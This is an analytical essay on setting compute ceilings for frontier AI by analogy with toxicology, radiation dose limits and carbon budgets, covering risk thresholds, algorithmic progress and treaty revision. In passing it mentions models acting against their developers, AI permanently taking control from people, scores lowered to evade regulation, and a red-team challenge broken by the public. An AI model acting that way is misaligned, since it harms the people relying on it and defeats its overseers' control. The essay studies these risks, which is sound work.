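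Tests of specific abilities define harm more exactly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all ten attempts. Two models released in April succeeded, GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six.

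It is tempting to call Opus 4.6 a no-effect level, but ten attempts are even fewer than the 50 animals in a cancer study. The highest success rate that is still consistent with ten failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Anterola and colleagues list the model's success rate as below 5%, but ten failed attempts are too few to establish that. Each attempt was also limited to 100 million tokens. Success rates kept rising as testers allowed more tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every time might succeed with a higher limit, and a ceiling on training compute doesn't restrict how many tokens it can use.

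Toxicologists let weak studies produce high no-effect levels, and AI regulators could avoid this mistake. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises evaluators to repeat a test with a larger sample if the confidence interval for its result overlaps the level considered intolerable. This gives the developer a reason to pay for a good test. The paper also recommends a margin of safety, such as acting when a model is halfway to the level of a human expert. Because that margin applies to abilities, which evaluators can measure, nobody has to convert an ability into FLOP.

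### Starting from a tolerable risk

Regulators of carcinogens start from a tolerable risk instead of searching for a harmless dose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how such a rule might look for AI. For example, a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage.

The forum post *upper bounds on tolerable risk* collects several numerical limits on tolerable risk from other industries. US aviation guidance requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below 1 in 1 billion per hour of flight, and American bridge designers aim for a failure risk of about 1 in 4,300 over the life of a bridge. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against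 risks that are hundreds of times less likely and could kill far fewer people.

For AI, governments and companies have mostly defined how severe an outcome must be to count as catastrophic or severe harm, but not how likely it may be. The American bills reviewed in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. None of the companies it assessed combined severity with probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

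Some companies publish numerical limits, but not for the probability of harm. One framework described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. A model that answers 4% of the restricted questions would meet the first requirement, even if one of those answers was the one a terrorist needed. Other policies rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as too vague to enforce consistently.

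Many developers instead ask how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they use different baselines. The choice matters because small increases can compound. If the baseline is always the previous model, ten successive models could each add 10% to the risk and together multiply it by about 2.6, though no single increase would look large.

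Anterola and colleagues have gone furthest towards an actual calculation. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they conclude that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would allow. Public release would therefore add roughly

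$1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ $67 billion a year

The method is transparent, but its result depends on the researchers' own assumptions about success rates, attack volumes and the effects of restricted access, as they stress. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law that applies it to a single incident, not to a year's total.

They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. For AI systems that automate AI research, they don't estimate harm and instead propose watching for a jump in the pace of progress. The method is therefore least developed for automated research, which is one of the main dangers that MIRI wants its ceiling to prevent.

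Even an agreed tolerable risk would not produce a ceiling without a curve connecting compute to risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a run of 10^28 FLOP carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and that governments will tolerate 1 in 1 million. The ceiling is then

risk proportional to compute: 10^28 ÷ 100,000 = 10^23 FLOP

risk proportional to the square of compute: 10^28 ÷ √100,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

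The choice of curve changes the ceiling by a factor of about 300. Toxicologists have the same problem when they extrapolate to very small risks, but they have observed tumours at the upper end of the curve, whereas for compute even the 10% figure is invented.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, rejects such estimates as a basis for policy. This objection is strong against calculating a ceiling from them but weaker against stating a tolerable risk, because *upper bounds on tolerable risk* makes a fair point that caution matters more than a perfectly calibrated estimate. A government that announced a tolerable risk of 1 in 1 million could still ask a developer to explain why its model meets that standard, and reject a poor explanation. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies use risk estimates to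 help set limits on capabilities, then base most decisions on those limits.

### Taking the safe end of an expert range

Setting a compute ceiling the way scientists set a planetary boundary would require asking experts how many FLOP they think it takes to train a dangerous model with current methods.

In the best-known survey on AI thresholds, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, such as that regulators should base compute thresholds on the compute used for existing models. They did not ask how many FLOP would be dangerous. The experts generally wanted thresholds to be justified, but reached no consensus on how to justify any particular one.

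Other surveys ask about probabilities or dates. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts that put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033. Dates are hard to convert into FLOP because the forecasters expect both better methods and larger training runs, and the forecasts don't show how much each contributes.

The ceilings in published proposals reflect more than beliefs about where danger begins, so they are not a substitute for estimates of the harm threshold. Taking the lowest ceiling would mean adopting the most cautious proposal.

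Unlike a harmless training run, an expert range is something regulators could obtain fairly cheaply. It would still leave a difficult choice. Imagine that the experts' answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^28 FLOP with a standard deviation of one and a half powers of ten. Two reasonable definitions of the safe end give

level that 5% of experts consider dangerous: 10^(28 − 1.64 × 1.5) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

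level that 1% of experts consider dangerous: 10^(28 − 2.33 × 1.5) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Moving from 5% to 1% cuts the ceiling tenfold. With 166 experts, the 1% definition depends on the views of one or two people. Regulators should choose the percentage before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the one that gives the ceiling they already wanted.

The experts would also all have to answer the same question. If one were thinking of superintelligence and another of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, their numbers could differ by a factor of a thousand even if they agreed on the facts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to reduce them. He expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present, but thinks the survey might reveal some unexpected agreement.

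### Adding duties below the ceiling

The duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable works because, under the linear model, every millisievert avoided reduces the estimated risk. Nobody can estimate the benefit of avoiding a FLOP in the same way. If danger appears abruptly at some level of compute, a developer who trains well below that level does not reduce the danger by using less.

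The graded part of radiation protection, in which an employer's duties increase with the expected dose, carries over much better. MIRI's monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP works the same way. To set such a level, a regulator only needs to know roughly which runs are worth inspecting and how many the inspectors can handle, not the harm threshold.

Experts are also more comfortable with this use. Those surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about the role of compute thresholds. Some valued them because outsiders can check them, while others thought developers could game them. But they widely agreed that regulators should not use compute alone to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable. This counts against any ceiling based on compute alone, though the participants were judging proxies for risk in general, not a treaty that starts with a ban and later allows exceptions.

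A trigger can still be too high. Nobody would check the methods used in runs below MIRI's monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is accepting the risk that a secretly improved method could produce superintelligence with less compute. That level is a fifty-thousandth of the largest published run. The margin seems comfortable, but its size is a guess, as is the ceiling.

Regulators could also use compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to decide what happens next. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of levels for hacking ability. At the lowest level, a developer would have to add safeguards once a model completes a simulated network attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero". They require the lower end of the rate's confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky attempt doesn't trigger the rule.

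This requirement doesn't achieve that. With their method, one success in ten attempts already gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so any success triggers the rule. If they required a lower end above 5%, a model would need three successes in ten. Mythos Preview would meet that condition and GPT-5.5 would not. The stricter version, which any success triggers, is probably the better choice for a trigger because a false alarm only leads to some extra safeguards, but it would be a poor basis for a ban.

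Their calculation also suggests duties that depend on who can use a model. A model too dangerous to release for anyone to download might be acceptable inside one company or for a few vetted customers. Restricting access in this way resembles controlling a worker's exposure to a radioactive source instead of banning the source. It helps against misuse, but much less against a model that might act against its developer, which is MIRI's main concern.

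### Deciding who may change the number

A compute treaty needs a way to correct its ceiling, as ICRP corrected its limit for workers. MIRI's draft assigns updates to a technical body under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. The draft lacks an agreed standard of evidence for raising the ceiling, and nobody else has produced one.

Past treaties offer little help with that standard. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies the conditions under which it should end because its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set out how a country may leave. He therefore compares several possible conditions for relaxing a compute ceiling. In his ratings, accuracy means how well a condition tracks the real risk:

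| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and preparation have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium |

The most accurate condition, progress, is also the least developed. It might mean that an expert council is satisfied, that developers can prove certain properties of their models, or that models resist determined attempts to misuse them. Finke describes a test of the last kind, in which paid testers attacked an AI system for 3,000 hours in total and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body that had raised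 the ceiling after the first result would have acted on a false assurance.

Finke's medium rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. He calls it weak evidence, and someone who wanted to keep the ceiling could deliberately cause an incident. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, so the condition would also have to define "serious", which would reopen the dispute over what counts as harm.

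Finke recommends a five-year ceiling, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the ceiling by two years or end it.

Under Finke's arrangement, the ceiling apparently lapses if the parties can't agree on an extension either, so a country that wants to resume training only has to refuse every proposal. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock between the United States and China leaves the ceiling in place. MIRI's default is safer if the danger begins abruptly, but Finke's may attract more signatures because governments are reluctant to accept a restriction that a rival can prolong indefinitely.

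A treaty could also raise its ceiling automatically by a small amount every day, on a published timetable, with a faster procedure for lowering it if someone discovers a more efficient training method. Gradual increases would avoid a sudden burst of much larger runs when a pause ends. Finke argues that with any fixed expiry date, developers could spend the pause preparing for that day. But the timetable would raise the ceiling even if safety research had made no progress, and there is no evidence for choosing one rate of increase over another.

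Countries may also want to leave early. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The remaining members would then have time to respond to a country that was catching up. A related draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is far stricter. Its Article XV requires a country that withdraws to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other members may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. That would discourage casual withdrawals, but a great power determined to leave might keep its chips.

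Reviewers will find it easier to justify lowering the ceiling than raising it. If a model trained just below the ceiling does serious harm, the ceiling was too high. But if years pass without such harm, reviewers learn little about the larger models that the ceiling forbids. The ICRP could learn about high doses from people who had already received them, while a treaty body would have to approve a larger run before it could observe one.

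## Where the comparison with compute ceilings breaks down

The calculations in the last section held training methods and data fixed, but both keep improving. Training compute differs from a radiation dose or a tonne of carbon dioxide in several other ways. Some of these differences only require changing a number in a method borrowed from those fields, while others make the method unusable.

### How long a safety margin lasts

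A dose of 20 mSv does as much damage today as it did in 1990, though scientists have revised their estimates of that damage. Training compute has no such fixed effect, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations every year. A fixed ceiling therefore permits increasingly capable models.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that it halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The study covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text.

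Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a sixfold fall. They combined the results of 38 standard tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the methods stayed the same, the score rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among leading models, better methods added about 0.297 to the score each year. To match a year of better methods with compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

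e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The 0.168 comes from only twelve models, and depending on the family, the answer could be anything from 1 to 50.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach each level of capability fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, while an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was nearly 60-fold.

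If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts log *M* ÷ log *g* years. The table applies this to a margin of 100, and to the fivefold gap between MIRI's ceiling and the compute used for gpt-oss-120B:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 100-fold margin lasts | A fivefold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 11 months |
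| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 5 months |

The highest rates are the least certain. Scher's results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and added that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The reader still thought threefold was too low. Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

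The fastest rates also might not continue under an effective ceiling. They measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability someone else has already reached, sometimes by training on the earlier model's outputs. If the ceiling prevented anyone from building a more capable model, developers would have nothing new to copy.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, because it traces most of the measured gains to a few changes that help large runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of progress may amount to a factor of only 20, whereas an earlier estimate was 22,000. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the same results imply a 2.2-fold improvement each year at 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a hundredfold margin would last nearly six years. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 2.2-fold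 rate is an extrapolation across five powers of ten.

The Epoch AI post gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At the tenfold rate, a toxicologist's hundredfold margin would last two years; across the interval, it would last between about one and seven. Other recent figures are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a rate of 3.2, based on falling prices for running models rather than training them. Even these slower rates would use up the margin within several years.

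A treaty body could respond by lowering the ceiling on a schedule. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, keeping the permitted capability constant would mean cutting a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 in two years, and MIRI's draft requires no monitoring of runs below 10^22.

Alternatively, a regulator could adjust the unit for efficiency gains. Radiation scientists multiply a neutron dose by a weight because neutrons do more damage, and AI researchers can similarly multiply a run's operations by the gain in efficiency to get its "effective compute". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Estimates of the annual gain differ so widely that few governments would want to base a ban on effective compute. Two years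 from now, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 9 × 10^24 at the threefold rate and 3.6 × 10^27 at the 60-fold rate.

Algorithmic progress only changes where the compute limit should be set, until that limit becomes too low to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that this would happen if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. One H100 running for a year performs about 1/16,000 of the operations in the largest published training run. Better algorithms would close that gap in about nine years if efficiency improved threefold a year, four years at tenfold, and less than two and a half at 60-fold. These estimates are rough because they ignore the difficulty of training a large model on one chip.

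MIRI's draft would restrict research to stop the drift, whereas no dose limit has ever depended on preventing discoveries. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research. He suggests that governments keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the best models. This monitoring would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

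### Raising capability without a larger run

Developers can also improve a model outside the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made afterwards can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Yet further training typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

For a model at MIRI's ceiling, 1% is 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the 10^23 that the draft allows for changing an existing model. On these figures, a developer could obey both limits and still produce the equivalent of a training run of 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is less alarming because the models MIRI used for comparison had also had further training, so the ceiling already accounts for the improvements developers knew about in 2025, though not for new ones.

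Another method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A saving like that would reduce a hundredfold margin to threefold. But the small model doesn't normally become more capable than the large one. Distillation therefore makes it harder to keep a dangerous ability rare, and matters less for preventing the ability from first appearing.

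The finished model can also do more computation each time someone uses it, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. This takes surprisingly little compute compared with training. Running a model requires roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training requires. If a model with 70 billion parameters works through 100 million tokens, the limit in the simulated network attacks described earlier, it performs about

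2 × 70 billion × 100 million = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

or a 70,000th of MIRI's ceiling. Inspectors looking for large training runs would never notice it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation at inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But it also notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. And if a dangerous ability required an enormous amount of computation, Barnett expects that only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

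Regulators might try to count the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it, weighting each as they weight neutrons and gamma rays. But the right weights would depend on the model and on how people use it, so nobody knows them before training. A ceiling on training compute therefore can't be the only safeguard, at any level.

### Why training runs don't add up like doses

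Under the linear model, a millisievert adds the same risk whoever receives it, so the NRC can put a single price on avoided radiation. Scientists can calculate a carbon budget because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming whoever emits it.

The harm from training compute doesn't add up across runs if the feared harm comes from one very capable model. If a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as one dangerous run but produce no dangerous model. A world budget of 10^26 FLOP would permit either option, and a tax on each FLOP would charge the same for both.

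Averaging a compute ceiling over several years fails for the same reason. ICRP lets a worker who received 40 mSv in one year compensate with lower doses in the next four. But staying far below a compute ceiling for four years doesn't make an enormous training run in the fifth year any safer.

The ceiling therefore has to apply to each run, but this leaves the total risk open. If every run just below the ceiling carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 700 runs would be

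1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 50%

Real training runs aren't independent, because developers use similar methods, so the runs may all be safe or all be dangerous. A treaty body would still have to consider both the number and the size of the runs it approves.

Misuse is closer to the radiation case. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation for cyberattacks, expected harm grows with the number of attempts, so each additional criminal who gets access adds to it. A quota or a price could make sense here, but it would have to apply to the use of models rather than their training.

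A treaty can't copy the carbon budget or the price on avoided dose, but a limit on each run survives this difference.

### Learning from harm

The ICRP lowered its limit for workers because researchers who had followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades found more cancers than expected. AI regulators could correct a compute ceiling in a similar way after some harms but not others.

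Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI, such as wars and attacks with new biological weapons. Governments could investigate such a disaster and lower the compute ceiling afterward, but they couldn't do so if AI systems had permanently taken control away from people.

Smaller incidents might provide a warning first. Scher and colleagues doubt this because they expect much harder control problems to appear only in models so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If they are right, we would learn little about the worst case from years of minor incidents. But if weaker models fail in the same ways, events such as the break-in at Hugging Face are valuable evidence. Researchers haven't settled which is true, and someone's willingness to start with a high ceiling and correct it later should depend heavily on the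 answer.

Climate scientists can't experiment with the collapse of an ice sheet either, but they can study past climates. AI has no comparable record.

Regulators could watch for sudden changes in the pace of progress instead of waiting for harm. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the pace hadn't changed. That false alarm rate would be tolerable for triggering an investigation, but not for triggering a ban.

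Barnett adds that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and recommends acting early. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't help set a compute ceiling, because it applies equally well at 10^22 and 10^27 FLOP.

Regulators have set dose limits and corrected them after people came to harm. They could correct a compute ceiling the same way for harms that people survive and can study, but more slowly because evidence is lacking. The precedent doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be left to correct the limit.

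### Models that nobody can recall

A radiation worker who reaches the limit can stop the dose from rising by leaving the area, but a dangerous model is harder to get rid of. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also creates many copies on different machines, and a developer who deleted them all would have no reliable way to prove it to a rival government.

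Training a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters everywhere, so controlling it could cost far more than preventing it would have.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is training a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but it is hard to prove that a model has been deleted, whether or not the ratings are right.

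A treaty body can raise a compute ceiling that is too low, but lowering one that is too high only prevents further training runs and leaves the dangerous model in circulation. Carbon dioxide poses a similar problem, since most of the warming it causes lasts for centuries. A ceiling that is too low also does some permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a useful medical model arrives. But the harm from a ceiling that is too high can't be contained, which still justifies a wider safety margin.

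Copied models may also become less dangerous with time. Heim and Koessler point out that risk depends partly on how well society can deal with attacks. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws will do less damage once programmers have fixed them. This decline in danger offers little protection if the model can do AI research, because it could help build a more dangerous successor.

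Irreversibility therefore changes the number, and gives regulators a reason to set the limit before the dangerous model exists.

### Developers want larger runs

A nuclear plant may save money by buying less shielding, but it has no use for the radiation its workers absorb. An AI developer wants the compute because larger runs usually produce better models. In this respect, training compute is more like coal than radiation exposure, and no international body can stop countries from exceeding a carbon budget.

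A ceiling also rewards developers for getting more capability from less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds add to companies' existing incentives for efficiency. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute with the same methods makes a model less capable and so less risky, and that better methods are ordinary progress, not evasion.

Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on the type of limit. Compute is expensive, so companies already have a reason to save it, and a reporting trigger probably adds little to that incentive. A ban on training above a ceiling adds more, because a developer at the ceiling can improve its models only through better methods. The ceiling may then speed up the progress in methods that makes it less effective, unless governments also restrict research.

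Others may cheat by splitting a training run between many small clusters. A hundred of the sixteen-chip clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could perform 10^24 operations in about a week if splitting the work between sites didn't reduce efficiency. It would reduce it somewhat, but Barnett notes that leading AI companies keep publishing better ways to train models across separate sites.

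Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each option has drawbacks. Lowering the permitted cluster size, for instance, would mean more intrusive searches for chips. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

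Arms control is probably a better guide here than radiation protection. As Barnett points out, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mutual distrust. A ceiling can still make sense when parties have an incentive to cheat, but inspection becomes essential. A treaty body that expects to miss some violations also has another reason to leave a wide margin.

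### A lower ceiling or rules about capabilities?

To deal with the uncertainty, MIRI proposes a low ceiling that the treaty body can change as needed. How often it would have to do so depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the ceiling would become more permissive by a factor of ten between annual reviews, but by a factor of only about 1.2 between monthly ones.

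Updates can raise the ceiling as well as lower it. Heim and Koessler note that a regulator who learns that the models above a threshold pose little risk should raise it. Cheaper chips are another reason to raise it, because they bring more small developers within its scope. Under a reporting rule, this means extra paperwork for firms that may pose little risk, but the size of the firm seems much less relevant to a ban meant to prevent catastrophe.

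Sara Hooker, who headed a research lab at the AI company Cohere, draws a different conclusion in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and argues that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, other ways of deciding which models deserve scrutiny, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. Cohere has a stake in such rules because it develops AI models, but MIRI also accepts that compute is only a rough guide to capability.

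Rules based on capabilities avoid two of the problems above. For example, a rule covering models that can complete a network attack applies no matter how few operations their training took. Evaluators can also test the finished model after any further training, and let it compute for a long time before answering.

Tests of a model's capabilities come late, because evaluators can run them only once the model exists. They can also miss things. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests often lack realism, and Barnett notes that a score is hard to translate into a level of risk. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable.

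Heim and Koessler describe compute as a very crude proxy for risk. It predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its capabilities, which predict its risk, but each of these predictions is imperfect. Still, they think Hooker pays too little attention to how existing rules use compute, which is mostly to decide which models to examine. In their scheme, a compute threshold selects models for testing, and the test results decide which safeguards the developer needs. They accept precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

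They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds. MIRI does the opposite, attaching the strictest requirement, a ban, to a compute level below that of the best models of 2025. The two views conflict because they rest on different assumptions about testing. If it is safe to train a model and test it afterwards, a ban based on compute alone is needlessly crude. If training is already the irreversible step, even an accurate test comes too late, and a crude limit that applies before training is better.

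Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Later evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues found that leading models began to improve almost twice as fast from about April 2024, shortly before developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The change fell just short of the doubling they required to call it an acceleration, and their method is prone to false alarms. Even so, the finding is a reason not to count on the link weakening gradually.

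Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives another reason to keep compute in the rules. New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold helps regulators decide which models to examine. It may also give them time to prepare. If an ability first appears at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the compute needed then falls tenfold a year, developers could reproduce it with 10^24 FLOP about 2.7 years later. Regulators could use that time unless the first model with the ability causes a catastrophe.
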